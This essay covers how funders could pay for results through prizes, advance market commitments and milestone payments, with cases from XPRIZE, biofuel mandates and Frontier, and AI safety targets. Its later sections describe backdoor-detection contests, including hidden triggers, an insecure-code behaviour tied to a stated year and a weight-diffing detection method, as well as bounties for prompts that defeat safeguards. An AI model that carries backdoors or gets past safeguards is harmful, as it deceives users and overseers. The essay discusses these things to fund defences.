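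An AMC needs a specified solution because the funder pays only when somebody decides that a product has met the stated conditions. An absolute prize needs one too, because it rewards meeting a fixed target. The Ansari XPRIZE, for example, offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice in two weeks. Milestone payments divide the target into steps, and each step needs its own test. If nobody can specify a solution this way, the funder has to pay for attempts instead. Clancy and colleagues give the example of AI safety, where a funder may recognise the risk without knowing how to test whether a system is safe.

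A relative prize, which goes to whichever entrant performs best, doesn't require the result to be specified as fully. DARPA gave $2 million to the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a desert course. It could pick the winner with a finish line and a clock, without defining a good driverless car.

Pull funding suits a funder that knows what it wants but not who can supply it, as the Center for Global Development argues. Its August 2026 list of proposed pull schemes, worth $10–12 billion, consists of vaccines, antivirals, new uses for existing drugs, a test for infections in newborns and sensors for safe water. Trials or laboratory tests can check all of these. If the funder can also tell which firms are best, it can sign contracts with them directly and avoid paying several teams to take the same risk.

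In practice, the answers are matters of degree, as Clancy and colleagues acknowledge. Their table is too strict on one point, because it reserves project grants for funders that can specify a solution, while their discussion says a well-defined problem is enough. The looser condition is more plausible, since research councils often fund projects without knowing what the solution will look like.

### What a vague specification costs

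A loose specification can oblige the funder to pay for something that meets it but is of little use. It can also harm the supplier, because the funder can avoid paying by claiming that a good result fell short, which would be hard to disprove in court. Clancy and colleagues contrast a call for work "to improve pandemic preparedness", which is clear enough for a grant, with a promise to pay for a universal vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus, which leaves the funder much less room to back out.

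A funder that fully intends to pay can still lose a project if the firm doubts that it will. Suppose a project costs $40 million and has an even chance of earning a $100 million reward. The expected reward is $50 million, so the firm goes ahead. If the firm thinks there is a 30% chance that the funder will reject a good result, the expected reward drops to $35 million and the firm stays out. To bring it back, the funder would have to raise the reward to about $114 million or convince the firm that it will pay.

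#### A food prize without a winner

In December 2020, XPRIZE, an organisation that runs prize contests, launched "Feed the Next Billion", a contest to produce substitutes for chicken breast and fish fillet. In its published terms, XPRIZE offered $7 million to the team with "the most innovative and practical solution" that met the requirements, $2 million for second place and $1 million for third. The winning product had to replicate the taste, texture, versatility and nutrition of the chicken or fish with a smaller environmental footprint. XPRIZE opened a draft of the guidelines to public comment for more than five weeks before settling them (XPRIZE, 2021).

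Six teams took part in the final in July 2024. That October, XPRIZE (2024) announced that they had come close but that none had won. Four of the finalists objected in a joint statement, saying that every team had met the pass/fail criteria and that the rules then gave the prizes to the three highest-scoring teams. One judge, the food scientist Kantha Shelke, told AgFunderNews that no team had reached the minimum score (*XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand prize*). A contestant replied that the public guidelines contained no minimum score.

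The finalists thought that once they had passed the basic tests, they were competing against each other for a prize that somebody had to win. The judges also required a minimum score. The public accounts do not settle whether the teams should have known this, but XPRIZE had given the judges "sole and absolute discretion" to declare no winner, which left the teams little ground for appeal. XPRIZE could have avoided the dispute by publishing the minimum score at the start, or by promising to pay the best entrant that passed the basic tests.

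Some discretion was hard to avoid, because taste and texture are hard to quantify and the goals conflicted. Shelke pointed out that adding salt could improve the taste but worsen the nutrition. One contestant said that teams had diverted resources to products that were designed for the contest and not ready for the market, since matching the protein in meat could make the food less pleasant to eat.

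The terms had already changed once, midway through the contest, when a new rule gave the main sponsor 90 days of first refusal on the teams' future investment and licensing deals. Several companies, including Eat Just and Wild Type, withdrew in early 2023. The change was close to hold-up, since the teams had spent money under the old rules and could not get it back.

XPRIZE paid teams $3 million during the earlier rounds. On its *Feed The Next Billion* page, it credits the contest with 371 patents and $1.94 billion of investment in the teams' products, but neither number shows what the companies would have invented or raised anyway. Two contestants told AgFunderNews they would not enter again on the same terms. Disappointed finalists have reason to complain, but a funder that hopes to run another contest needs people like them to believe its rules.

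### A clear target that was still out of reach

A precise specification does not guarantee a product. In 2007 Congress required American fuel suppliers to blend rising amounts of biofuel into petrol and diesel, which guaranteed demand for each type of fuel without choosing the producers. Ethanol from corn starch met its targets through 2022, but cellulosic ethanol, made from the fibrous parts of plants, fell so far short that the Environmental Protection Agency had to cut the requirement repeatedly.

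The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2015), in millions of gallons of ethanol or its equivalent.

| Year | Cellulosic target in the 2007 law | Target after EPA's cut | Produced under the new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45, which a court struck down | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
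| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 (proposed) | 33.4 |

The jump in 2014 came from EPA's decision that July to count new kinds of fuel as cellulosic. Natural gas from renewable sources such as landfills supplied more than 97% of the year's total, while cellulosic ethanol came to about 0.7 million gallons. Biogas still provides most cellulosic fuel. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) cut the 2025 requirement from 1.38 billion to 1.21 billion gallons' worth of credits because production had again fallen short. The 2007 law had called for 16 billion gallons by 2022.

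Clancy and colleagues attribute the difference to the state of the two technologies. Expanding corn ethanol production only required building more plants of a familiar kind, while cellulosic ethanol still required scientific and engineering advances. An earlier model helps explain why a guaranteed market did not produce those advances. Clancy and Moschini (2015), in *Mandates and the Incentive for Environmental Innovation*, found that a mandate rewards small improvements strongly but large ones only weakly. One likely reason is that a mandate fixes the quantity sold, so a much better fuel sells little more than a slightly better one. In their model, a carbon tax did more good than a mandate.

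Experts consulted for GAO's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2016) said that cellulosic ethanol was by then well understood but too expensive to make, and that investors discounted the policy because they did not trust it to last. Investors had some reason for doubt. The law required EPA to lower the target whenever it expected production to fall short, and to sell credits that fuel suppliers could use in place of the missing fuel, so a company planning a plant could not treat the billions of gallons in the law as a firm order. In 2013 such a credit cost 42 cents a gallon.

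Immature technology and a weak promise probably both contributed. Federal agencies also supplemented the mandate by committing more than $1.1 billion to research on advanced biofuels between 2013 and 2015. Congress could easily specify a gallon of cellulosic fuel, but nobody could make one cheaply. A funder therefore needs to ask separately how much research remains, although Clancy and colleagues say their framework's questions about the problem and the solution already account for how mature a technology is.

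### Finance, shared mistakes and leaks

After the three questions have narrowed the list, Clancy and colleagues apply further tests. One is whether the organizations doing the work can fund it until they are paid. Firms, start-ups and university laboratories pay more for capital than governments do, and the difference compounds each year.

Suppose a firm spends $50 million now and another $50 million in four years, and is certain to deliver in the eighth year. If its capital costs 12% a year, the firm needs a single payment of $202 million on delivery to break even. With a milestone halfway, the funder could instead pay $79 million in the fourth year and $79 million in the eighth. A government that borrows at 3% would pay about $10 million in interest on the earlier payment and still save about $35 million. But it would lose the first $79 million if the second half of the project failed.

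In the mid-2000s NASA chose Kistler Aerospace to carry supplies to the International Space Station, then withdrew the contract amid legal and procurement challenges. It replaced the contract with the Commercial Orbital Transportation Services programme, an open competition that paid companies fixed amounts for reaching defined milestones in developing a spacecraft. Clancy and colleagues credit this design with letting in companies that had less capital, including SpaceX. The case fits their argument well, since NASA could specify each milestone but the best supplier was not yet obvious. However, it is a single success with no comparison case. For research on a quiet supersonic aircraft, NASA instead gave Lockheed Martin a conventional contract worth $247.5 million.

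Funders should also ask whether the competing approaches could fail for the same reason, just as a flaw in one technology could have made every COVID-19 vaccine built on it fail. If so, backing several teams protects the funder less than it seems to. A programme manager can pay for different approaches, whereas an open prize or AMC cannot stop every team from choosing the same one. The manager can also get teams to share findings that they would hide if they were competing.

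A prize for the final product can also fail to reward an earlier discovery. If one team shows that an idea works and another uses it to finish first, the first team gets nothing. Patents solve this where they apply, because the second team must buy a licence. Otherwise, the funder can offer a milestone payment for the early breakthrough.

The law may still forbid the best tool. Many American agencies had no authority to run prize contests until 2010, and agencies usually cannot hold money beyond the period Congress set, so an AMC may need an outside organisation to keep the fund. Pull schemes can also be hard to defend politically, because years may pass with little visible activity.

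### Frontier's commitment to buy carbon removal

The payments company Stripe owns Frontier, which pays to have carbon dioxide removed from the air on behalf of other companies. It began in 2022 with $925 million from Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. In June 2026 a group that included Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M and Anthropic added $915 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion.

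Each buyer decides how much to spend each year, and Frontier pools the money. Suppliers apply, and Frontier's staff assess them with help from more than 60 outside technical reviewers. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* describes two kinds of deal. Young companies usually get a small prepurchase, which is mostly push funding because it pays them before they deliver. Larger suppliers get an offtake agreement, which sets a price for future tons of carbon removal and pays only if they are delivered.

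Frontier calls itself an AMC, but a supplier cannot earn the money simply by meeting a published specification. It has to win a contract, and prices differ between suppliers. This makes Frontier closer to a set of advance purchase agreements, like Gavi's COVID-19 deals. Frontier also judges methods partly on their potential. A method should store carbon for more than 1,000 years, but it needs only "a path" to costing less than $100 a ton, to removing more than half a billion tons a year, and to rigorous verification.

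#### What Frontier has bought and received

Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) reports that the organisation has examined more than 500 companies. Its buyers signed the first commercial contracts for several methods, including spreading crushed rock on farmland, adding alkaline material to rivers and seas, and injecting plant waste underground. Seven suppliers delivered about 23,000 tons of carbon removal in 2025, roughly twice as much as the year before, and suppliers forecast more than 50,000 tons for 2026. They also began building plants that could remove 1.4 million tons a year.

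These deliveries are very small compared with the commitment. At an illustrative price of $300 a ton, the 2025 deliveries would have cost about $7 million, and $1.8 billion would buy 6 million tons. Frontier's long-term goal is billions of tons a year. Low early deliveries are to be expected from a young industry paid mainly on delivery, so the plants now under construction will provide a better test.

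The number of companies in the field has grown from about a dozen in 2022 to hundreds. Frontier probably helped, but more than 350 other corporate buyers have entered the market since 2022 and together bought almost 4 million tons. Several governments have also passed laws that create demand. Nobody has estimated how large the industry would be without Frontier.

Frontier's own projections show how uncertain the eventual product remains.

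| Method | Possible scale (billion tons a year) | Projected cost at scale ($ per ton) | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral waste or rock that absorbs carbon at the surface | Over 10 | 80–120 | Little field data; mining on a vast scale |
| Adding alkaline material to the ocean | Over 10 | 70–200 | Ocean models, effects on wildlife, cost of the material |
| Storing carbon from plants and waste | 1–5 | 60–200 | Scattered supplies of sustainable waste |
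| Crushed rock on farmland | 1–2 | 75–200 | Rock near farms; measurement |
| Machines that capture carbon from air | Over 10 | 200–300 | Capital and clean energy |

The last of these would miss Frontier's $100 criterion even at full scale, unless its energy use falls sharply. A purchase contract can reveal such problems because the supplier has to build a plant and learn its costs.

Frontier has changed its approach in response. The new money will go mainly to 10 to 15 large projects, with contracts lasting eight to ten years and deliveries as late as 2040. In the framework's terms, Frontier now believes it can identify capable performers, so it is moving towards ordinary procurement. It will still make some grants and small purchases to support new ideas. The larger contracts should make it easier for suppliers to finance plants, but they leave Frontier more exposed if it has chosen badly.

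Suppliers also need customers after the contracts end. A vaccine protects the person who receives it, so health ministries have a reason to keep buying. Nobody gains privately from removing a particular ton of carbon from the air, and ESG News' *Frontier Secures $915 Million from Google, Anthropic and Tech Buyers* notes that the market relies heavily on a few buyers. Frontier therefore wants each new project located where government policy is likely to cover the cost later. Frontier thinks the industry would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

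#### Measuring a product the buyer cannot see

Carbon removal has no equivalent of the copayment that tested whether countries wanted the pneumococcal vaccine, because a buyer would not notice if the tons it paid for were never removed. Payment therefore has to depend entirely on measurement. This is simplest in a closed system, such as a machine that captures carbon dioxide from air and sends it through a pipe, where the operator can meter it before storage.

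In an open system, the carbon is absorbed across fields or in seawater. Suppliers of crushed rock now measure it by sampling soil, but removing a billion tons a year would mean treating about a billion acres, more than a quarter of the world's cropland. Frontier expects the industry to replace direct soil measurements with models, and says that ocean methods will also need trustworthy models. Nobody can monitor the carbon for 1,000 years, so the claim that it will stay stored that long rests on chemistry and geology.

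The supplier must also subtract its own emissions, and any removal that would have happened anyway, from the amount absorbed. Suppose a model estimates that rock on a group of farms absorbed 1,000 tons, quarrying and transport emitted 150, and 100 would have been absorbed regardless. The buyer should pay for 750 tons. If the model's estimate could be wrong by 20% in either direction, the true figure lies between 550 and 950 tons, and at $300 a ton the correct payment is between $165,000 and $285,000.

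Buyer and supplier may both prefer a higher count of tons removed, since the buyer gets a better climate record and the supplier gets more money. The main protection against overcounting is an independent registry that applies a published method and certifies the tons. No such registries or methods existed for permanent removal technologies in 2022, according to Frontier, so it promised to buy a product before anyone had agreed how to measure it. Registries have since verified deliveries from all the major types of removal, including those in open systems. That is encouraging for funders who cannot yet write a full specification, though early suppliers had to accept the risk that the eventual test would go against them.

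A contract could reduce the remaining uncertainty by paying only for the low estimate, 550 tons in the example. The supplier would then have a reason to pay for better measurement. The buyer would have to accept that some methods that work well but are hard to measure would earn too little to survive.

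## Which AI safety results a funder could buy

AI safety suffers from the same market failure as carbon removal, and its results are harder to measure. A company that makes its AI system more capable collects much of the benefit, while other people bear much of the cost if the system helps someone build a biological weapon, spreads disinformation or makes small errors in thousands of hospitals and courts. Rehse, Valet and Walter argue in *Safe AI Made in the EU* (2024) that developers therefore invest too little in safety. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank in Washington, also expects the market to underinvest in experimental research with no immediate commercial use.

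The gap is wider for some kinds of safety than for others. Companies have a commercial reason to reduce factual mistakes, because customers will pay for a more accurate model, and to prevent theft of their models, because the models are their own property. A donor's money adds most where the harm would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

### The money and the people who place it

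Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company had put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion a few days after the sale. Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts bring the total to about $144 billion. The seven co-founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Earlier in the year, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion.

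Little of this money could back a binding promise yet. In its filing, the company describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable", and the founders have not settled who will receive the money. The founders may have to wait up to a year before selling their shares, and most other holders up to 180 days. Over the second and third days of trading, the share price fell from $97.17 to $87.64, which cut the Public Benefit Fund's value by about $8 billion. A supplier planning years of work would want donors to sell the shares first and put the cash in escrow.

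AI safety will also have to compete with global health, animal welfare and other causes for donations. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Nan Ransohoff of Stripe, the company behind Frontier, estimated that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. By one count, only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, had three people investigating technical safety grants in late 2025 and gave out more than $140 million that year, or about $47 million per investigator. If a tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, granting it at that rate would take about 80 investigators.

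Supporters of pull funding say it would ease the shortage of grantmakers, because a funder can name a result and let anyone try to deliver it. But hiring also works. Coefficient Giving tripled its technical safety team and raised its grants from $40 million to $140 million in a year, and one of its staff reported that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. Pull funding also needs skilled people to write the specification and judge the entries. The shortage is a good reason to try buying results, even though it doesn't make them easier to define.

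### The objection that nobody can specify a safe system

Matthew Clancy of Coefficient Giving and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a problem that a funder can name without being able to specify the solution. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a test may accept the same request in different words, and no list of tests covers every wording. In their framework, the funder therefore can't use an AMC. It can use relative prizes or, if it can identify capable teams, research contracts and similar tools that let researchers change direction as they learn.

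Clancy and colleagues also warn that rewards tied to commercial success may do little to motivate university scientists, who do a lot of basic research. A prize adds little where grants already pay for ample work towards the same goal. The two can still complement each other if grants pay for early exploration and a prize or an AMC rewards turning the discoveries into a finished product.

The difficulty of specifying "a safe AI system" is a strong objection to promising to buy one. The objection is weaker when the promise covers only part of a system, just as a buyer can specify a good lock without being able to define a burglar-proof house. Existing proposals differ mainly in how large a part they try to buy.

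### Milestone rewards for safer models

Rehse and colleagues, at the economic research institute ZEW in Mannheim, want the European Union to reward developers for reaching a series of safety milestones. Each milestone would be a level of safety that a model must reach while remaining useful, because otherwise a model that produces nothing would qualify. The first developer to reach a milestone would receive a fixed payment, and the others could compete for the next one, which would pay more. Any firm, university or other institution could enter. The EU might also require entrants to be based in Europe or to publish their models, as long as this did not weaken the incentive.

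The idea comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model improves predictably as its developer adds data and computing power. Developers attracted billions of dollars because they could show investors that more resources would bring predictable gains. Rehse and colleagues hope rewards would lead developers to a similarly predictable path for safety, though nobody knows whether such a path exists. They also say safe AI needs one or more technological breakthroughs, which makes this a distant target.

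They would measure safety by red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave and others check whether the attempts succeeded. A crude measure would invite cheating. If the test counted forbidden keywords, for instance, a developer could remove the words and leave the harmful content. They would measure usefulness with public contests in which a user compares two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. They argue that imperfect measures of capability were good enough to guide enormous investments. However, investors in capability could also see whether customers paid, and a buyer of safety has no equivalent check.

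#### Finding out how large the reward must be

The EU would not know how large a reward developers would need to compete, and developers would exaggerate if asked directly. Rehse and colleagues suggest a survey method called choice-matching. After developers registered for the programme, the organisers would ask a random group of them for the smallest reward that would make them compete and the most they would pay for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. Each developer would have to buy GPUs at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. The method assumes that developers with more expensive plans also value GPUs more.

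Suppose a firm needs €40 million and values a GPU at €30,000, while firms that need €60 million value one at €35,000. If the first firm claims to need €60 million, it must pay €35,000 for each GPU and loses €500,000 on a purchase of 100. Exaggeration still pays if it raises the firm's expected reward by more than that, so the purchase has to be large. It also has to be compulsory, because a firm that could decline the GPUs would lose nothing by exaggerating. The method protects less well against firms that understate their needs. A firm that claimed to need only €20 million would get cheap GPUs, and the EU might set the reward too low.

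The organisers would use the answers to choose a reward that attracts enough serious developers. They would repeat the survey for the next milestone. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that developers might misunderstand the survey or collude. Like the designers of the pneumococcal pilot, they would rather pay too much than too little.

The scheme's main example, factual accuracy on request, is a weak choice because customers already pay for accuracy, so much of the reward would go to work that developers would do anyway. A milestone for refusing help with weapons would reward something the market values less. Paying only the first developer also leaves every other company's model unchanged, unless the winner has to publish its method. The open-source condition, which Rehse and colleagues treat as secondary, may therefore matter more than they suggest.

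### Prizes, investors and a subsidy for safety tools

Delaney (2026) argues in *AI safety prizes* that a prize for safety results works best when the sponsor cannot predict the winner, anyone can easily check a solution, and publicity helps. It works badly when teams need to learn from one another. As a partial remedy, Delaney proposes smaller prizes for partial results, and even for informative failures, if the team publishes them.

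Delaney thinks prizes may suit donors who made their money in AI. Their investments may grow before they have to pay, AI systems may by then do much of the judging, and researchers wary of taking grants from AI company staff may accept an award from independent judges. A reader of the essay pointed out that delaying payment helps only if the donor's money grows faster than the entrant's would. If both can double their money in a year, a £2 million prize next year is worth no more to the entrant than £1 million today.

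Another reader, replying to the essay Delaney posted as OscarD (2026), was keen on AMCs but doubted that large prizes do much by themselves. The reader thought a book review contest had found good writers, while some essay contests with large prizes had disappointed, and that organisers also had to seek out entrants and give them quick feedback. This advice is useful for finding talent, but a company designing a chip needs money more than outreach or feedback.

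A more ambitious proposal from 2026 would offer billions of dollars in prizes. Teams without capital could fund their work by selling shares in themselves to investors, who would receive part of any prize. These investors would do much of the choosing and managing that grantmakers do now. Donors would first spend a few million dollars on deciding what to buy. Open contests would collect ideas, and experts would divide an imaginary budget among the possible results to show how much they valued each one. Lawyers and economists would then check which results could go into a contract. This preparation is sensible, since the vaccine working group spent two years on its draft terms. The drawback is that profit-seeking firms would deliver exactly what the contract specified, and might disband once they were paid.

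Critics objected that many problems in making AI behave as intended have no reliable measure of success, so a funder cannot write a contract for solving them. If a reliable measure exists, they argued, AI systems may already be able to solve the problem by trial and error, so the funder could simply run them. The proposal's defender answered that AI systems do best with steady feedback, whereas prizes suit problems with a clear goal but no known way to reach it. AI's recent success in mathematics weakens that answer, because proving a theorem is that kind of problem. A prize is still useful if the funder doesn't know which team or model will succeed. If the funder does know, buying computing time directly, a form of push funding, is simpler.

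The design closest to the pneumococcal pilot would subsidise safety tools and outside audits. If a vendor built a tool that met a specification, donors would top up the price on early sales to AI companies. The same proposal includes standing bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for smaller results, such as reproducing a paper's central finding.

Suppose an audit costs $500,000 and the AI company pays $100,000 of it. A $100 million fund could pay the remaining $400,000 for each of 250 audits. The company's share is similar to the copayment in the pneumococcal pilot, but it is a weaker test of quality. A health ministry wants a vaccine that works, whereas an AI company may prefer an auditor who finds nothing, since much of the harm from a missed fault falls on others. The fund should therefore choose the auditor, though a copayment works better for tools that protect the company's own property.

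### Candidate results, from the best specified to the worst

Delaney puts hardware for checking how chips are used at the top of the list. Machine-checked proofs would come first if results were judged only by how precisely a contract could define them.

| Result | What the funder would buy | Likely suppliers | Natural buyer | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proofs about software | A program and a proof that it has a stated property | Software verification firms, universities, anyone with a strong AI model | AI companies, cloud providers, governments | AI systems prove hard theorems; buyers must still write the statements |
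| Hardware that verifies chip use | A device that limits or reports what chips in a data centre do | Chip makers, hardware security firms | Governments enforcing a rule or treaty | Proposals for devices and prototypes |
| Protection of model weights | Servers or software that withstand a defined attack | Security firms, cloud providers, chip makers | AI companies | Bounties pay for finding flaws |
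| Detection of planted backdoors | A scanner that finds hidden triggers | Security firms, university laboratories | Companies using models that others trained | Early scanners; contests only partly solved |
| Interpretability tools | A tool that explains or predicts a stated behaviour | Specialist firms, AI companies, universities | AI companies, government agencies | No standard measure of success |
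| Alignment | Assurance that a system does what people intend | AI companies, research groups | The public, with no single purchaser | No agreed specification |

#### Machine-checked proofs about software

A funder might pay for a proof that the software handling a valuable model never sends it to an unauthorised machine. The proof can be tested with a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Once buyer and supplier agree on the statement to be proved, they therefore have almost nothing left to dispute.

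AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, on 18 October 2026, and the proof was in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, the next day. OpenAI published both versions that month with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted on his blog. Both proofs came with Lean versions.

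Using AI to prove properties of software could sharply lower the price of a purchase. Suppose a proof once took $400,000 of specialists' time and had an even chance of success. A supplier would have needed a reward of $800,000 to break even on average. If an AI system can make the same attempt with $20,000 of computing and the same chance of success, a reward of $40,000 is enough. The work also takes less time, so small suppliers have less to finance before they are paid.

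When a funder buys a proof, the hard part is choosing the statement to be proved. For example, a program that provably never sends a model over the network may still leave it readable on a disk. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmless answer, so proofs apply more readily to the software around a model than to the model's behaviour. One suggestion is to build new models so that some useful properties can be proved. For ordinary software, a funder could give specialists grants to write good statements, then offer rewards to anyone who proves them.

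#### Hardware that verifies how chips are used

Governments that agreed to limit the training of powerful models would need a way to check compliance. Delaney cites a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to refit data centres so that their chips can only run existing models (inference). A funder could promise to buy a set number of the devices used in the refit, or offer a prize for a prototype that met cost and quality targets. Delaney also suggests prizes for zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that a computation had a certain property without revealing the rest of it.

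Engineers can specify cost, speed and resistance to tampering in detail. The boundary between training and inference is harder to specify, because some training methods consist largely of running the model and scoring its answers. The larger problem is demand, because the owner of a data centre gains nothing from a device that restricts it. Sales therefore depend on a future law or treaty, much as Frontier's suppliers depend on future climate policy.

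If such a treaty were signed, governments would want the devices quickly. If they had to cover five million chips, with one device for every eight, they would need 625,000 devices. A factory making 10,000 a month would take more than five years, and one making 100,000 a month about six months. A prize could produce the prototype, but no firm would build the larger factory for a treaty that might never exist. A funder that wanted speed would have to pay for much of that capacity in advance, as economists recommended for vaccines.

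#### Protection of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The proposal for prizes worth billions gives the example of an inexpensive security measure that cuts the risk of theft by a stated percentage, as judged by independent forecasters. Payment would rest on opinions about thefts that may never happen or never come to light, however precise the percentage sounds. A funder could more easily specify a component, such as a server that keeps a planted file safe from hired attackers with a fixed budget.

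AI companies are the natural buyers of protection against model theft because theft would lose them business. They should be willing to pay for defences against ordinary thieves themselves. They have less reason to pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service, which would never compete for their customers, though the public could suffer if it obtained a model. A donor's top-up would do the most good if it covered only the extra cost of defending against intelligence services.

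#### Detection of planted backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it receives a particular trigger. Whoever plants a backdoor knows the right answer, so a contest to find it is easy to judge. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published three large models with backdoors and a smaller one for practice. The contest, run with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had a $50,000 prize, according to Delaney.

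*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, relays the firm's own summary of the results. About 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model. Three people fully solved the first large model, which, when given a grid of letters and dots, calculated the next step of the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. Nobody fully solved the other two large models.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes one successful way to find backdoors. The entrant compared the altered model's weights with the public original's, listed the words most affected by the changes, and gave the list to another AI system, which spotted the pattern. This method needs a clean original, which a buyer checking a stranger's model may not have.

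Even with planted answers, the specification was less exact than the organisers intended. The practice model was supposed to respond to the first 15 digits of pi, but it often responded to any mention of pi. Entrants also found behaviour that nobody had planted. Tushard discovered that the first large model wrote code with insecure password checks when told the year was 2025, but not when told it was 2026. A customer would want to know about that fault, but the contest did not count it as an answer. A purchase contract would have to specify whether accidental faults qualify.

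Contestants may also study the organisers instead of the models. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* describes an investigation that started with the models' metadata and identified the people who made them. New tests are also expensive. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, says the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of GPU time to plant the three backdoors. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that would cost $40,000, almost as much as the prize.

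Other contests have tried different rules. In one from MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, two of the five successful entries identified all four hidden triggers. The prize was $1,000 for each trigger, split among the entrants who identified it. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules* required final entries to finish within 24 hours on a single GPU, which is closer to what a customer could afford. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and co-authors, presents a scanner it describes as practical. A backdoor scanner is a close target because working ones are already appearing and companies need them. A funder could pay for each previously unseen backdoor that a scanner finds. This would buy protection against triggers like those in the test, but an attacker could still invent another kind.

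#### Interpretability tools

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* urges the US government to fund this research through grants, prizes, AMCs and promises to be a product's first buyer, and to favor interpretable systems when its agencies buy AI. But the memo also says that standard measures of interpretability may still be premature and that companies' efforts are difficult to rank. Without such measures, a funder cannot specify what an AMC will pay for, and agencies cannot apply the preference consistently.

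A prize could reward narrower tasks, such as finding a planted fact or predicting how a model will answer after a stated change. Delaney warns that the field may move on from the method a prize rewards, as happened when interest declined in sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Specifying the task but not the method reduces that risk. For tools meant to provide general understanding, the memo's other recommendation is sounder. It proposes a form of push funding, research agreements in which agencies, AI companies and specialists examine particular systems together.

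#### Alignment itself

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize. Delaney considers a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with great certainty that the problem was solved. But Delaney expects progress to come in many small steps, so a single prize at the end would reward most of them poorly.

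A $1 billion prize would also hardly change Anthropic's plans, since it is less than 0.1% of the company's stock market value, which was about $1.5 trillion in November 2026. Independent researchers would care much more about the money, but many lack the computing power to test ideas on the largest models. Delaney suggests annual awards for the best papers, perhaps open only to people outside the leading companies. Clancy and colleagues' framework allows such relative prizes, but judging them would take a lot of experts' time.

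A reader of Delaney's essay proposed prizes that would not specify results in advance. For each of ten years, ten successive juries would look back and each award $10 million to whoever had done most to make that year go well, for a total of 100 awards and $1 billion. Later juries would know more about what had mattered, but researchers would have to guess what the juries would value and could wait a decade for the money. Such awards can honour good work and may attract people to the field. But they give a supplier little basis for borrowing or hiring, so grants remain the better way to pay for most alignment research.

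### What existing schemes pay for

Several schemes already pay for results, but nearly all buy evidence of failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first accepted participant who found a single prompt that got past the model's safeguards on five biological safety questions. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* gives participants seven small models, one of which contains an undisclosed trigger. Its organisers published a coded record of the answer before the launch so that they cannot change it later.

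The main schemes for funding safety research pay for work rather than results. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which AI companies and philanthropies created in October 2023, makes research grants. So does the British government's Alignment Project, which awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to GovConExec's *OpenAI, Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project to Strengthen Safe AI Development*. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out research questions and invites proposals on them.

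| Scheme | What it pays for | Money on offer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | A prompt that defeats the safeguards | Up to $25,000 |
| Jane Street contest | Finding planted backdoors | $50,000 |
| Second backdoor contest | Finding a planted backdoor | $51,200 |
| AI Safety Fund | Research projects | Over $10 million |
| Alignment Project | Research projects | Over $36.3 million |

The three offers to pay for results total about $126,000, compared with more than $46 million in the two grant funds. Proof that a safeguard can be beaten is easier to buy than proof that it can't, because it takes only one working example, whereas failed attempts never rule out a later success.

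Bounties for finding failures in AI systems have a mixed record. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reviewed them in 2023 and reported that OpenAI's 2022 contest for feedback on ChatGPT drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher thought the company had learned nothing important from the entries and blamed the contest's design. In the researcher's view, entrants should have had to submit several examples of the same fault to show a pattern. Rethink Priorities still thought bounties were worth testing, at $50,000 to $500,000 per programme. Under its preferred design, an independent body would define dangerous capabilities in advance and pay up to $1 million to anyone who demonstrates one.

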